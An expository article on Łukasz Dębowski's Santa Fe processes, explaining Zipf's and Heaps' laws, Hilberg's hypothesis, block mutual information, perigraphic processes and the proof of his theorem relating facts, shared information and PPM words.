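# Łukasz Dębowski's Santa Fe processes and the theorem about facts and words

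## Power laws in text and the information measures behind them

A Santa Fe process is a simple mathematical model of a text in which every statement picks one item from an endless list of facts and gives its value. Łukasz Dębowski, a researcher at the Polish Academy of Sciences, found it in 2002 and later used it to illustrate his theorem about facts and words. According to the theorem, as a text gets longer, the number of independent facts in it can grow no faster than the information shared by two neighbouring stretches of the text, and that information can grow no faster than the number of distinct word-like strings. "Faster" here refers to powers of the text's length, so square-root growth counts but logarithmic growth does not. Linguists have studied such power laws for about a century, beginning with words.

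### Zipf's law and Heaps' law

A few words make up much of any text, and most words are rare. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon plotted the probability of English words against their rank, with logarithmic scales on both axes. The points lie near a straight line of slope −1, and the word at rank k has a probability of roughly 0.1/k. "The", at rank 1, has probability 0.071, and "of", at rank 2, has 0.034. This pattern is an instance of Zipf's law, under which the k-th most frequent word has a frequency roughly proportional to k^(−α), with α close to 1. An exponent of exactly 1 cannot hold for an infinite vocabulary because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so Shannon had to cut his list off at rank 8,727. Models with infinitely many words therefore use α above 1.

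Under Heaps' law, the number of distinct words in a text grows as a power of the text's length, with an exponent below 1. This follows from Zipf's law when words are drawn independently. Suppose the word of rank k has probability c·k^(−α) at every draw. After t draws, that word has appeared c·t·k^(−α) times on average, which is more than once for ranks below (ct)^(1/α). Most of those words have appeared by then. The expected number of rarer words that have appeared is also proportional to (ct)^(1/α), so the vocabulary grows as t^(1/α). With α = 2, a text of 10,000 draws contains about 138 distinct words and a text of 40,000 draws about 276.

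Dębowski (2011), in *Excess entropy in natural language*, gives a shorter argument that does not assume independence. If a text has V different words and the rarest occurs once, then by Zipf's law the most frequent occurs V^α times. If the most frequent word also makes up a constant share of the text, the length of the text is proportional to V^α, which is Heaps' law again.

Dębowski (2025) notes in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* that simple fits to corpora of about a million words often give α near 1 and a vocabulary exponent near 0.8, whereas the derivation would predict a vocabulary exponent close to 1.

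A more basic problem is that Zipf's law requires neither meaning nor memory. If a monkey hits letter keys and the space bar at random, the frequencies of the strings between spaces also obey a version of the law. Dębowski pursued this line of work partly to show that monkey typing cannot account for what people use language to do. Word counts can't demonstrate this. The monkey's output has no dependence between one stretch and the next, and measuring dependence requires information theory.

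### Stationary and ergodic texts

Information theory treats a text as one outcome of a random process, an infinite sequence of symbols in which every finite string has a probability. The process is stationary if that probability does not depend on the string's position in the sequence. By the ergodic theorem, the relative frequency of any string in a stationary process converges to a limit as the text grows, but the limit may differ between outcomes. The process is ergodic if every such limit is the same for all outcomes.

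*Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?* (Dębowski, 2017) gives the example of a book chosen at random from a library. The word "bijection" will be frequent if the book is about mathematics, and "fossil" if it is about palaeontology, so the frequencies of keywords depend on which book is chosen. If the book could continue forever on its topic, those frequencies would stay random in the limit, and the process would be nonergodic.

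Tossing a coin with a random bias is a simple example of a stationary process that isn't ergodic. The coin's chance of heads, θ, is drawn once, uniformly between 0 and 1, and the coin is then tossed forever. The process is stationary because the probability of any sequence of tosses doesn't depend on when the sequence starts. It isn't ergodic because the share of heads tends to θ, which differs from run to run. For any fixed θ the tosses are ergodic, so the whole process is a mixture of ergodic processes. Every stationary process is such a mixture.

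Nonergodicity is therefore hard to test for in language. A reader with one endless text sees only one component of the mixture and cannot tell from it whether other components were possible. Real books are also finite, and whether a collection of them has a lasting random topic depends on how the collector put it together.

### Entropy and block mutual information

Entropy measures unpredictability, here in bits. For blocks of n symbols it is

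H(n) = −Σ P(v) log₂ P(v),

where the sum runs over all strings v of length n. For n tosses of a fair coin, H(n) = n. The entropy rate h is the limit of H(n)/n. It is also the limit of H(n) − H(n−1), the uncertainty about the next symbol for a reader who knows the n−1 symbols before it. A fair coin has h = 1, and a text that repeats "ab" forever has h = 0.

Two adjacent blocks of length n have entropy H(n) each and H(2n) jointly. The difference,

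E(n) = 2H(n) − H(2n),

is the block mutual information, the number of bits that one block gives about the next. Any part of H(n) proportional to n cancels out of it. If H(n) = hn + g(n), then E(n) = 2g(n) − g(2n), and so pure noise contributes nothing, however much of it there is. For the fair coin E(n) = 2n − 2n = 0. For the "ab" text with a random starting letter, H(n) = 1 at every length and E(n) = 1, since the first block reveals which letter comes at which position and there is nothing else to learn.

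The coin of unknown bias lies in between. One toss is as likely to be heads as tails, so H(1) = 1. Two tosses of the same coin agree with probability 2/3, so H(2) is about 1.918 and E(1) is about 0.082 bits. For longer blocks, only the number of heads in the first block helps predict the second, because the order of the tosses gives no information about θ. That number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to n, so its entropy is log₂(n + 1), and E(n) can be no larger, as Dębowski (2014) shows in *Hilberg Exponents*. A thousand tosses therefore give less than 10 bits about the next thousand. E(n) actually grows more slowly than this bound. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, find that a source with K unknown parameters gives (K/2)·log₂ n bits to leading order, so with one unknown bias, each doubling of the block length adds about half a bit.

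Markov sources behave much the same. In a Markov source of order k the next symbol depends only on the k symbols before it. If the transition probabilities are fixed and the alphabet has D symbols, the first block helps only through its last k symbols, and E(n) never exceeds k·log₂ D. If chance sets the transition probabilities once, before the text begins, a reader can also learn them from the counts of strings of length k + 1. There are D^(k+1) such strings and each count takes at most n + 1 values, which gives Dębowski's bound:

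E(n) ≤ D^(k+1) · log₂(n + 1).

The bound is logarithmic in n, but its constant can be very large. With 26 letters and a space, and k = 4, the constant is 27^5, more than 14 million. Since E(n) can never exceed n·log₂ 27, the Markov bound in that case rules out no further values of E(n) until the blocks reach roughly 80 million characters.

A hidden Markov source, which emits symbols according to an unseen state, has E(n) no larger than the logarithm of the number of states. This limit applies to more elaborate monkeys with any finite number of internal states. Bialek and colleagues distinguish sources whose shared information stays finite, grows logarithmically, or grows as a power of the length. If language is in the last group, no finite-state source could have produced it.

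### Hilberg's conjecture

Wolfgang Hilberg, a German engineer, made a suggestion of this sort in 1990, based on data from Shannon that were nearly forty years old. Shannon had asked a subject to guess English text one letter at a time, trying again after each mistake until the letter was right. He used a hundred 15-letter passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, and ran a similar test in which the subject had about 100 letters of context. He then used the number of guesses to compute upper and lower bounds on the uncertainty of the next letter. The bounds were 2.1 and 1.2 bits at the fifteenth letter, and 1.3 and 0.6 bits with 100 letters of context.

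Hilberg replotted Shannon's results on logarithmic scales, saw about a dozen points near a straight line, and conjectured that H(n) is proportional to √n for blocks of any length. Read literally, this makes the entropy rate zero, so that a reader with enough context could predict the next letter with certainty. Dębowski finds that unrealistic, while allowing that he may be wrong. He works instead with a weaker form that permits ordinary noise as well. If

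H(n) ≈ hn + A·n^β, then E(n) ≈ (2 − 2^β)·A·n^β,

whatever the value of h. Hilberg's hypothesis, in the sense now usual, is that E(n) for natural language grows as a power of n in this way. The original conjecture implies it, with β = 1/2. The converse fails, because E(n) carries no trace of the linear term.

The evidence available in 1990 was thin. Shannon had measurements for contexts of up to 14 letters and a single one near 100. The measurements were also noisy. In theory both of his bounds can only fall as the context grows, yet his upper bound rises from 2.2 bits at the sixth letter to 2.8 at the seventh, then falls to 1.8 at the eighth. Other curves had also been proposed. Dębowski recalls in *On Hilberg's Law and Its Links with Guiraud's Law* that Hoffmann and Piotrovskij suggested in 1979 that H(n)/n approaches its limit exponentially, and that Petrova had fitted such a curve to French,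 with a decay length of only three or four letters.

A power law describes what happens as n goes to infinity, so even perfect data for up to 100 letters, less than two lines of print, would have done little to establish one. For any stationary source, there is a Markov source of order 99 that gives every string of up to 100 letters exactly the same probability. The two sources have identical block entropies as far as Hilberg's plot extends, but beyond it the Markov source's E(n) levels off.

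Counting strings was not enough to extend the plot because, as Dębowski points out, estimating H(n) from raw frequencies takes a sample of about 2^H(n) symbols. At one bit per letter, that is about 10^30 letters for n = 100. The physicist Werner Ebeling and his collaborators counted strings with improved estimators and again found an exponent near 1/2 for English and German (and near 1/4 for classical music), but they could trust their entropies only up to about 30 characters. Later work extends much further. Compression programs give an exponent near 0.8. The language-model measurements in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) span three orders of magnitude and give exponents between 0.56 and 0.66.

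### The Hilberg exponent and Kolmogorov complexity

To compare growth rates exactly, Dębowski defines the Hilberg exponent of a quantity s(n) as

hilb s(n) = lim sup log⁺ s(2^n) / log 2^n,

where log⁺ x is log(x + 1), or zero if x is negative. In words, evaluate the quantity at text lengths 2, 4, 8 and so on, divide its logarithm by the logarithm of the length, and take the highest value to which the ratio keeps returning. A quantity that grows as n^β has exponent β, whatever constant multiplies it. One that stays bounded or grows logarithmically has exponent 0, which covers the coins and the Markov sources above. For E(n) the exponent is at most 1, because E(n)/n tends to zero in any stationary process with finite entropy per symbol.

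The exponent is a limit, so the ratio at a finite length can be far from it. At about a million symbols, the ratio is 0.22 for log₂ n, whose exponent is 0, and 0.998 for 1000·√n, whose exponent is 1/2. Empirical work therefore fits slopes to curves instead of computing the ratio directly. Because the definition uses an upper limit, a positive Hilberg exponent guarantees fast growth at infinitely many lengths but not at every length. Dębowski constructed a source for which the ratio for E(n) repeatedly returns to a positive β and falls back towards zero.

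Entropy is defined for a probability distribution, and nobody knows the right distribution for English. The corresponding measure for an individual string u is its Kolmogorov complexity K(u), the length in bits of the shortest program that prints u and marks its own end (a self-delimiting program). A million zeros have a very short program, while a record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than itself. An infinite binary sequence is algorithmically random if, for some constant C, its first k digits have complexity at least k − C for every k, so no program can compress any initial segment by more than a fixed amount. Fair coin tosses produce such a sequence with probability 1. Specific random sequences can also be defined, such as the binary digits of the halting probability Ω, the probability that a program whose bits come from coin tosses eventually stops.

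No algorithm computes K(u) in general, but any compression program gives an upper bound on it, up to a constant for the length of the decompressor. The algorithmic information shared by two strings u and v is K(u) + K(v) − K(u, v), which measures shared information for individual texts as E(n) does for distributions. If a program can compute the probabilities of a source, the average complexity of its n-symbol texts lies between H(n) and H(n) + 2·log₂ n + C, and the two measures of shared information give the same Hilberg exponent. Complexity can exceed entropy by an amount that grows as a power of n when no program can compute the probabilities.

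## Santa Fe processes: texts that describe an endless list of facts

A coin of unknown bias or a Markov source has a finite number of parameters, and a reader who has estimated them has little left to learn. A Santa Fe process instead produces text made up almost entirely of facts from an endless list, so the reader always has more to learn.

### Narration and knowledge

Number the facts 1, 2, 3 and so on. Before the text begins, toss a fair coin for each fact and record the result, 0 or 1, as its value Z_k. Then, at each step i of the text, draw a fact number K_i with probabilities

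P(K_i = k) = p_k = k^(−α)/ζ(α), α > 1,

where ζ(α) = 1 + 2^(−α) + 3^(−α) + … makes the probabilities add up to 1. The draws are independent of each other and of the coins. The i-th symbol of the text is the pair

X_i = (K_i, Z_{K_i}),

which one can read as the statement "fact number K_i has value Z_{K_i}". Dębowski calls the sequence of fact numbers the narration and the list of values the knowledge.

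With α = 2, about 61% of statements concern fact 1, 15% fact 2 and 7% fact 3. A text might begin:

(1,0) (1,0) (3,1) (1,0) (2,1) (1,0) (1,0) (7,0) (2,1) (1,0) (1,0) (3,1)

These twelve statements give the values of facts 1, 2, 3 and 7, but not those of facts 4, 5 and 6. The statement (3,0) can't occur later, because every statement about fact 3 copies the same entry of the list. Two statements about the same fact always agree, and this consistency is the only link between different parts of the text. A fact's value adds one bit of surprise when the fact first comes up and none after that.

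The probability of a text is therefore the product of p_k over all the statements, times 1/2 for each distinct fact, or zero if the text contradicts itself. Shuffling the statements does not change this probability. The model has no grammar and no topic that lasts for a paragraph, and Dębowski does not present it as a realistic model of language. His more general definition allows the narration to be any stationary ergodic sequence in which every fact number has a positive probability, but the calculations below need independent draws.

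Dębowski dates his discovery of the Santa Fe process to August 2002. The name comes from a footnote in his *On the Vocabulary of Grammar-Based Codes and the Logical Consistency of Texts* (2008), which appeared in a journal in 2011. He wrote that he had found no "plausible scientific name" for the process and that it should probably be named after the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, because he discovered it while visiting. Machine-learning researchers later arrived at the same model independently.

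Mathematically, the facts in a Santa Fe process are only bits, which can be taken as the truth values of independent propositions. People who heard Dębowski present the process often asked him what the facts were supposed to be. In *There Are Fewer Facts Than Words*, Dębowski (2022) answers by describing how they behave: they have two possible values, they are independent, and they persist, so that the text returns to each of them infinitely often. The model does not specify where the facts come from. Tossing a coin for fact k when the narration first reaches it, and remembering the result, gives the same distribution as tossing all the coins in advance. The list can therefore stand for a world that existed before anyone wrote about it, or for a heritage, such as a fictional world, that authors invent as they go and later authors respect.

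Dębowski thinks it unlikely that the facts in real texts are the digits of the halting probability Ω. These digits are independent in the required sense and encode a great deal of mathematics, but people would need supernatural powers to discover them at a power-law rate. He expects the facts to concern "more everyday" objects and leaves identifying them to future research.

### How much two blocks share

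The entropy of n statements has two parts. The narration contributes n·H(K), where H(K) is the entropy of a single draw, and each distinct fact adds one bit. Hence

H(n) = n·H(K) + V(n), with V(n) = Σ_k (1 − (1 − p_k)^n),

since 1 − (1 − p_k)^n is the probability that fact k comes up at least once in n draws. V(n) is the expected number of distinct facts. The part proportional to n cancels out of the block mutual information, which leaves

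E(n) = 2V(n) − V(2n) = Σ_k [1 − 2(1 − p_k)^n + (1 − p_k)^(2n)] = Σ_k (1 − (1 − p_k)^n)².

Each term is the probability that fact k appears in both blocks. So the number of bits of information that two adjacent blocks share is the expected number of facts they have in common.

Dębowski (2011), in *Mixing, Ergodic, and Nonergodic Processes with Rapidly Growing Information between Blocks*, obtains this sum by a slightly different route and then finds its growth rate. Write β = 1/α. Replacing the sum by an integral over k changes it by at most 1. For large n, (1 − p_k)^n is close to exp(−n·p_k), and substituting t = n·p_k turns the integral into

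β·(n/ζ(1/β))^β · ∫₀^∞ (1 − e^(−t))² t^(−β−1) dt.

Integration by parts gives (2 − 2^β)·Γ(1 − β)/β for the last factor, where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The result is

E(n)/n^β → (2 − 2^β)·Γ(1 − β)/ζ(1/β)^β.

The process therefore satisfies Hilberg's hypothesis with exponent 1/α. Any exponent between 0 and 1 is available by choosing α.

For α = 2 the limit is about 0.81, so E(n) is close to 0.81·√n. When n = 10,000, the text contains about 138 distinct facts on average, as in the Heaps' law example, and the limit formula gives 81 bits of information shared with the next 10,000 statements (the exact sum is about 80.5). Most of the text's entropy comes from the narration. A single draw of K has an entropy of about 2.36 bits, so the narration contributes about 23,600 bits and the facts contribute well under 1% of the total. But the draws are independent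 and carry no information about later statements, so the power law comes entirely from the facts.

This also shows that a simple mechanism can produce a power law in E(n), although finite-state sources cannot. A Santa Fe process just looks up facts in a list, and the list is unusual only in being endless.

### Counting only the unbroken run

One way to count the facts in a text, which Dębowski uses in his earlier paper, is to fix a method for reading values off the text and a threshold δ above 1/2, then count every fact that the method gets right with probability at least δ. With α = 2, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.9, there are 51 such facts. The count depends on the distribution of the process and is the same for every text of a given length.

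The version of *Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?* published in 2018 counts facts in a way that depends on the text itself. Dębowski takes a function g(k; text) that returns 0, 1 or "don't know" for each fact k, and counts how many facts it gets right in an unbroken run from fact 1. In the twelve-statement text above, the run has length 3, so fact 7 doesn't count.

This discards information, but the total number of correct answers would be a useless measure for a single text, because a function that ignores the text and always returns 0 is right about half of an infinite list. Its unbroken run ends at the first fact with value 1, so the run's average length is only 1. A run also takes few bits to describe, since its length specifies which facts are in it, whereas a scattered set of 138 fact numbers can take many bits. This matters because the proofs compare the number of facts with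 amounts of information.

For α = 2 and n = 10,000, the first gap in the list comes near fact 50 on average. Some 88 of the 138 facts that the text mentions lie beyond it. Even so, the run has the same Hilberg exponent as the total. The probability that at least one of the first m facts is missing is at most

m·(1 − p_m)^n ≤ m·exp(−n·m^(−α)/ζ(α)).

If m = n^(1/α − ε) for a small positive ε, the exponential becomes exp(−n^(αε)/ζ(α)), which goes to zero faster than any power of n. So the run is almost always longer than n^(1/α − ε). It can't be longer than the number of distinct facts, whose average grows as n^(1/α). Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the exponent is 1/α. The run grows more slowly than the number of distinct facts, but only by a factor that is a power of log n, which doesn't affect the Hilberg exponent.

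### Strong nonergodicity

The Santa Fe process is stationary but not ergodic. The statement (3,1) has long-run frequency p_3 in texts where fact 3 has value 1, and zero in all others. Each possible list of values gives a separate ergodic component, so the process is a mixture of uncountably many components.

Dębowski calls a coin flip a probabilistic fact if it is made before the text begins and a reader can determine it from any long enough stretch of the text. He calls a stationary process strongly nonergodic if it has infinitely many such facts, meaning that there are independent fair coin flips Z_1, Z_2, … and a function g such that, for every k and every starting position, the probability that g(k; the next n symbols) equals Z_k tends to 1 as n grows. In a Santa Fe process, g looks up the value in the text and succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p_k)^n, which tends to 1 for every k. In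 the library example, one can read the flips as the binary digits of a single number between 0 and 1 and treat that number as the book's topic. A strongly nonergodic process therefore has a continuum of possible topics, whereas an ordinary nonergodic process may have only two.

The coin of unknown bias is also strongly nonergodic. Its bias θ is uniform between 0 and 1, so the binary digits of θ are independent fair coin flips, and a long enough run of tosses determines each digit. After n tosses, the share of heads is typically within about 1/(2√n) of θ, which settles roughly the first (1/2)·log₂ n digits. Ten thousand tosses settle six or seven. Quadrupling the number of tosses adds only one digit, whereas quadrupling the number of statements in a Santa Fe process with α = 2 doubles the number of facts revealed. Strong nonergodicity alone therefore doesn't determine how much a reader can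 learn from a text, so Dębowski's theorem compares rates of growth.

### One fixed list

Strong nonergodicity is as hard to test for as ordinary nonergodicity, since a single endless text shows only one list of values.

Dębowski's solution is to remove the coins. Replace the random values Z_k by the digits z_1, z_2, … of one particular algorithmically random sequence z. He calls these digits algorithmic facts. The text is now

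X_i = (K_i, z_{K_i}),

and since z never varies, each statement depends only on its own draw K_i. The statements are independent draws from one distribution, and the process is ergodic.

The process's block mutual information is zero because its probabilities already include the list z, so the first block gives no further information about the second. Kolmogorov complexity does not take z as given. A program that prints the text has to contain the digits of z that occur in it, so two neighbouring blocks still share algorithmic information, and the amount still grows as a power of n.

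Dębowski's definition of a perigraphic process uses a computable function g that extracts digits of an algorithmically random sequence z from n symbols of the process. A stationary process is perigraphic if, for some g and z, the average length of the unbroken run of correct digits has a positive Hilberg exponent. The Santa Fe process with a fixed list is perigraphic, with exponent 1/α.

Without the condition on the rate, every stationary process would qualify, because g could depend only on the text's length. Given a text of n symbols, g could estimate the halting probability Ω by running the first n programs for n steps each and checking which have stopped. As n grows, every digit of the estimate eventually becomes correct. Since the digits of Ω are algorithmically random, g would recover infinitely many algorithmic facts from any text, even a string of zeros, but far too slowly for a power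 law.

### Why no program can compute a perigraphic distribution

Dębowski proves that every perigraphic process has an uncomputable distribution, meaning that no program can take a string and calculate its probability. The proof compares two bounds on the average complexity of an n-symbol text.

Let S be the length of the run that g reads from the text. Anyone with the text and the number S can run g and print the first S digits of z, which have complexity at least S − C. The text must therefore contain about S bits of information about z, apart from a few terms of order log S for stating S and similar overheads. Now suppose that the whole of z is available free of charge. The shortest programs for the texts still form a code in which no codeword is the beginning of another, and the average length of such a code cannot be less than the entropy H(n). Without z, the programs have to supply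 the missing information themselves. Writing s for the average of S, this gives

average K(text) ≥ H(n) + s − 6·log₂(s + 1) − C′.

If a program could compute the probabilities, it could also give each text a codeword whose length matches its probability. This is the bound from the previous section:

average K(text) ≤ H(n) + 2·log₂ n + C″.

The two bounds together give s − 6·log₂(s + 1) ≤ 2·log₂ n + c for some constant c. The average run would then grow no faster than log n, its Hilberg exponent would be zero, and the process would not be perigraphic.

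No program can compute the probabilities of a Santa Fe process when its sequence z is algorithmically random. The statement (k,1) has probability p_k if z_k = 1 and zero otherwise, so a program that computed these probabilities could print z digit by digit, which no program can do for such a sequence.

By contrast, the version with random coins is not perigraphic when α is computable, by the same theorem, because its probability formula is then easy to evaluate. It is still strongly nonergodic. Fair coin tosses produce an algorithmically random sequence with probability 1, so a text sampled from the random version is also a typical text from a version with some fixed incompressible list. Both descriptions fit the text, so no test on that text alone can distinguish them.

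*A Refutation of Finite-State Language Models through Zipf's Law for Factual Knowledge* (Dębowski, 2021) connects the two descriptions with two points of view. The probabilities in a speaker's mind have to allow for facts the speaker hasn't learned yet, and Dębowski takes them to be computable but nonergodic. The frequencies in the resulting stream of speech, where the facts are fixed, are ergodic but uncomputable. Shannon's information theory suits the probabilities and Kolmogorov complexity suits the frequencies, so later results have a probabilistic and an algorithmic version.

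### Facts that change

Many of the things people write about, such as borders and languages, change over time. In a variant that Dębowski introduced in 2011, fact k flips to its opposite value with probability r_k at every step, whether or not the text mentions it. If every r_k lies strictly between 0 and 1, any statement about fact k eventually goes out of date, and the process is mixing, which means that events far enough apart in the text are nearly independent. Mixing processes are ergodic, so this variant has no probabilistic facts.

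The shared information E(n) can still grow as n^β when facts flip. If r_k/p_k tends to zero as k grows, E(n)/n^β has exactly the same limit as before. If r_k is no larger than p_k, E(n) still stays above some positive multiple of n^β. The ratio matters because fact k comes up about once in 1/p_k statements, and a reader can use an old statement only if the fact has probably not flipped since. With α = 2, fact 100 comes up about once in 16,000 statements. If r_k = k^(−3)/2, it flips only about once in two million, and r_k/p_k tends to zero as k grows. If r_k = 1/2 for every k, each fact is decided by a new coin toss at every step, and E(n) is zero.

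The variant shows that permanent facts cannot be inferred from shared information. Its E(n) grows as a power of n, with any exponent between 0 and 1, yet it has no probabilistic facts. The process is also not perigraphic if α and the flip rates are computable, because its distribution is then computable too.

### Three letters instead of infinitely many

All the processes so far have an infinite alphabet, because every pair (k, z) is a separate symbol. Real writing systems are finite, and the theorem about facts and words applies only to finite alphabets. Dębowski therefore spells out each statement in the letters 0, 1 and 2, as

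b(k) z 2,

where b(k) is the number k in binary without its leading 1. The letter 2 marks the end of a statement, the digit before it is the value, and the digits before that give the fact number once the reader restores the missing 1. The first five statements of the sample text, (1,0) (1,0) (3,1) (1,0) (2,1), become

02 02 112 02 012

without the spaces. The resulting sequence isn't quite stationary, because its first letter always begins a statement. Averaging over all possible starting positions fixes this, and the coded process is ergodic exactly when the flip rates make the original so.

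Coding lowers the constant in the power law but does not change the exponent. If a statement takes L letters on average, the limit of E(m)/m^β for blocks of m letters is the limit for the uncoded process divided by L^β. For α = 2, L is about 2.7, so 10,000 letters contain about 3,700 statements and share about 49 bits of information with the next 10,000 letters. Dębowski later found a simpler perigraphic example over a finite alphabet, the Oracle processes, in which random typing supplies the narration.

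## The theorem about facts and words

The coded Santa Fe process has only three letters, yet its text reveals facts at a power-law rate. According to the theorem about facts and words, any such text must also contain a power-law number of distinct strings. The version that Dębowski proved in 2018 applies to stationary sources with a finite alphabet. It compares the Hilberg exponents of three averages over texts of length n:

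hilb (facts) ≤ hilb (shared information) ≤ hilb (PPM words + PPM order).

"Facts" here means the length of the unbroken run. The probabilistic version compares probabilistic facts with E(n) and requires a strongly nonergodic source. The algorithmic version compares algorithmic facts with shared algorithmic information and holds for every stationary source.

### PPM words

PPM predicts each letter from the k letters before it, which are its context. If a context has occurred N times before and the letter "a" followed it M times, PPM gives "a" the probability (M + 1)/(N + D), where D is the size of the alphabet. The first k letters have no full context and get probability 1/D each. The product of these probabilities is a probability for the whole text, and its negative binary logarithm is the length of the compressed text in bits. The PPM order is the k that gives the shortest compressed text,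 and the PPM words are the distinct substrings of the original text that are k letters long for that k.

If the text is "ab" repeated ten times, the code with k = 0 is 21.9 bits long, more than the 20 bits needed at one bit per letter. With k = 1, PPM soon predicts that "b" follows "a" and "a" follows "b", and the code shrinks to 7.8 bits. With k = 2, the code grows to 8.6 bits because PPM has to start with two unpredicted letters. The PPM order is therefore 1, and the text has two PPM words, "a" and "b".

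The complete PPM code mixes all values of k, so it is at most 2·log₂(k + 2) + 1 bits longer than the code for the best k. In a text from a Markov source of order m, the PPM order eventually stays at or below m. The text then has at most D^m PPM words, however long it gets.

### From facts to shared information

Let s be the average length of the run of facts that a reader can get right from a block of n letters. If the reader already knew all the facts, the block would be less surprising, by about one bit for each fact in the run:

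H(n) − H(block, given the facts) ≥ s − 2·log₂(s + 1) − 3.

The logarithm covers the information in the length of the run itself.

Knowing the facts can't make the block too predictable, though. In a strongly nonergodic process any long enough stretch of text reveals the facts, and this includes the text after the block. A reader who had seen the whole infinite future would therefore know every fact and a good deal else. In a stationary process, even that reader has hn bits of uncertainty about the block. So H(block, given the facts) is at least hn, and

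s − 2·log₂(s + 1) − 3 ≤ H(n) − hn.

The proof that perigraphic distributions are uncomputable already contains the corresponding bound for algorithmic facts. The block's average complexity exceeds H(n), and therefore hn, by at least s − 6·log₂(s + 1) − C′.

It remains to connect H(n) − hn, which concerns one block, with the information shared by two. Since E(n) = 2H(n) − H(2n),

E(n)/2 = H(n) − H(2n)/2,
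E(2n)/4 = H(2n)/2 − H(4n)/4,

and so on. When these lines are added, everything cancels except H(n) and a remainder that tends to hn. The result is a telescoping sum:

E(n)/2 + E(2n)/4 + E(4n)/8 + … = H(n) − hn.

If E(n) stays below n^γ for all large n, with γ < 1, the sum stays below n^γ/(2 − 2^γ). So the exponent of H(n) − hn is at most that of E(n). It is also at least that of E(n), because no term of the sum is negative. The same argument works with average complexity in place of entropy, which completes the proof of the first inequality in both versions.

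The Santa Fe process with α = 2 is consistent with the theorem. A block of 10,000 statements mentions an average of 138 distinct facts, and two such blocks share about 81 bits, which is 2 − √2 times the number of facts. The theorem allows the number of facts to exceed the number of shared bits because it compares only their growth exponents, and here both quantities grow as √n.

### From shared information to words

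Let L(n) be the average length of the PPM code for n letters. It can't be less than H(n), so L(n) − hn is at least H(n) − hn. For every stationary source, L(n)/n tends to the entropy rate h, so the telescoping sum also applies to L. The exponent of L(n) − hn is therefore no larger than that of 2L(n) − L(2n), which is the number of bits saved by compressing two adjacent blocks together instead of separately. The code must reach the entropy rate because, if L(n)/n tended to a higher rate h′, the sum would equal L(n) − h′n, which could be smaller than H(n) − hn.

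To bound the saving, Dębowski splits the PPM code for a fixed k into three parts:

- k·log₂ D bits for the first k letters
- the bits that the remaining letters would need if PPM knew in advance how often each letter follows each context
- the cost of learning those frequencies

Cutting a text in two never increases the second part, since each half then gets frequencies that fit it exactly. Apart from the first k letters, the saving can therefore come only from learning. PPM has to learn the frequencies twice if it compresses the blocks separately and once if it compresses them together. Each distinct context has its own set of D frequencies, and with k equal to the PPM order these contexts are the PPM words. If the two blocks together contain V PPM words, the saving is at most about

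2D·V·(log₂ 2n + 3) bits,

plus a term proportional to the PPM order for the opening letters. The factor log₂ 2n doesn't change the exponent, which gives the second inequality. It holds for algorithmic information too, because the Kolmogorov complexity of a text exceeds the length of its PPM code by at most 2·log₂ n and a constant.

This bound is loose for short texts, so the theorem becomes informative only as the text grows. For a three-letter alphabet and blocks of 10,000 letters, the bound allows just over 100 bits per PPM word, while such blocks from the coded Santa Fe process with α = 2 share only about 49 bits.

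### Why combining words does not help

Dębowski notes that the result seems paradoxical. A thousand words make a million two-word phrases, so a small vocabulary should be enough to describe any number of facts.

The alphabet of the three-letter code never grows, but the number of strings that a compressor must store to make use of old facts grows with the number of facts. If PPM has already read the value of fact 1000 and has to predict it again, it needs ten letters of context to recognise the fact, namely the nine digits of its address, 111101000, and the 2 before them. The stored value doesn't help PPM predict fact 1001, whose value came from a separate coin toss, so each fact needs its own string. The theorem counts these strings as words. By the same standard, a two-word phrase that a reader has to remember as a unit also counts as a word.

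Statements that follow from a rule don't count as separate facts in the theorem, because they are not independent. For example, a text of correct sums can state endlessly many truths with ten digits, but one short program computes them all.

Other listeners told Dębowski that facts and words are the same thing, which would make the theorem a tautology. He replied that words correspond roughly to objects, following Saussure's account of a linguistic sign as a string paired with a meaning. A fact is a proposition that is true or false, and people usually need several words to express one.

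The theorem applies to the coded Santa Fe process but not to the original, because PPM's formula (M + 1)/(N + D) requires a finite alphabet. In the coded process, the facts and the shared information have exponent 1/α, so the PPM words and PPM order together must grow with an exponent of at least 1/α.

### Why the converse fails

The coded version of Dębowski's variant with flipping facts has a power law in E(n) but no probabilistic facts, so shared information doesn't imply facts. Its PPM words and PPM order must still grow with an exponent of at least β, because the second inequality requires only stationarity and a finite alphabet. The gap between the exponents for facts and for words can therefore be any number between 0 and 1, since β can be.

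The algorithmic converse also fails. The variant's average shared algorithmic information grows at least as fast as E(n), even when α and the flip rates are computable, so that the process is not perigraphic.

Many PPM words don't imply much shared information either. One example is the text produced by tossing a fair coin repeatedly and writing 0 for heads and 11 for tails. A source with two hidden states can produce this text, so two blocks share at most one bit. But the probabilities for the next letter depend on whether the current run of 1s has even or odd length, which PPM can determine only if its context is longer than the run. Contexts of k letters that are all 1s have a frequency proportional to 2^(−k/2), so they become rare as k grows, but in a long enough text, resolving them still improves prediction overall. The best k therefore grows in proportion to log n, and the number of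 distinct strings of that length grows roughly as n^0.58. A power law for PPM words thus rules out every Markov source but not every finite-state source.

### Versions of the theorem from 2011 to 2022

The first complete proof, published in 2011, defines a text's words using the shortest grammar for that text. Such a grammar is a list of rules that replace symbols with strings to produce that text and no other. Dębowski gives the example of a song in which "Good morning to you" comes twice, followed by "Good morning, dear children" and "Good morning to all". The song's vocabulary size is five because his grammar has one symbol for "Good morning", one for "Good morning to", one for "Good morning to you" with its comma, one for a comma and a space, and one for the whole song. In longer texts, these symbols often match words or set phrases, even if the text has no spaces.

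According to the 2011 theorem, a text that describes n^β facts has a vocabulary of at least about n^β/log n. The proof again compares compressing two blocks separately with compressing them together. One grammar can be split into two by copying its rules. Each rule of a shortest grammar produces a string that occurs at least twice in the text, so the copies add at most about the vocabulary size times the length of the longest repeat to the total grammar length.

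Dębowski therefore had to keep repeats short, so he assumed that the source has "finite energy", meaning that the probability of any particular continuation falls at least exponentially with its length, whatever came before. The length of the longest repeat then grows no faster than log n on average. He could verify the condition for the coded Santa Fe process only for β above about 0.77, which excludes α = 2. Finding the shortest grammar is also likely to be intractable for long texts, so the theorem was hard to test.

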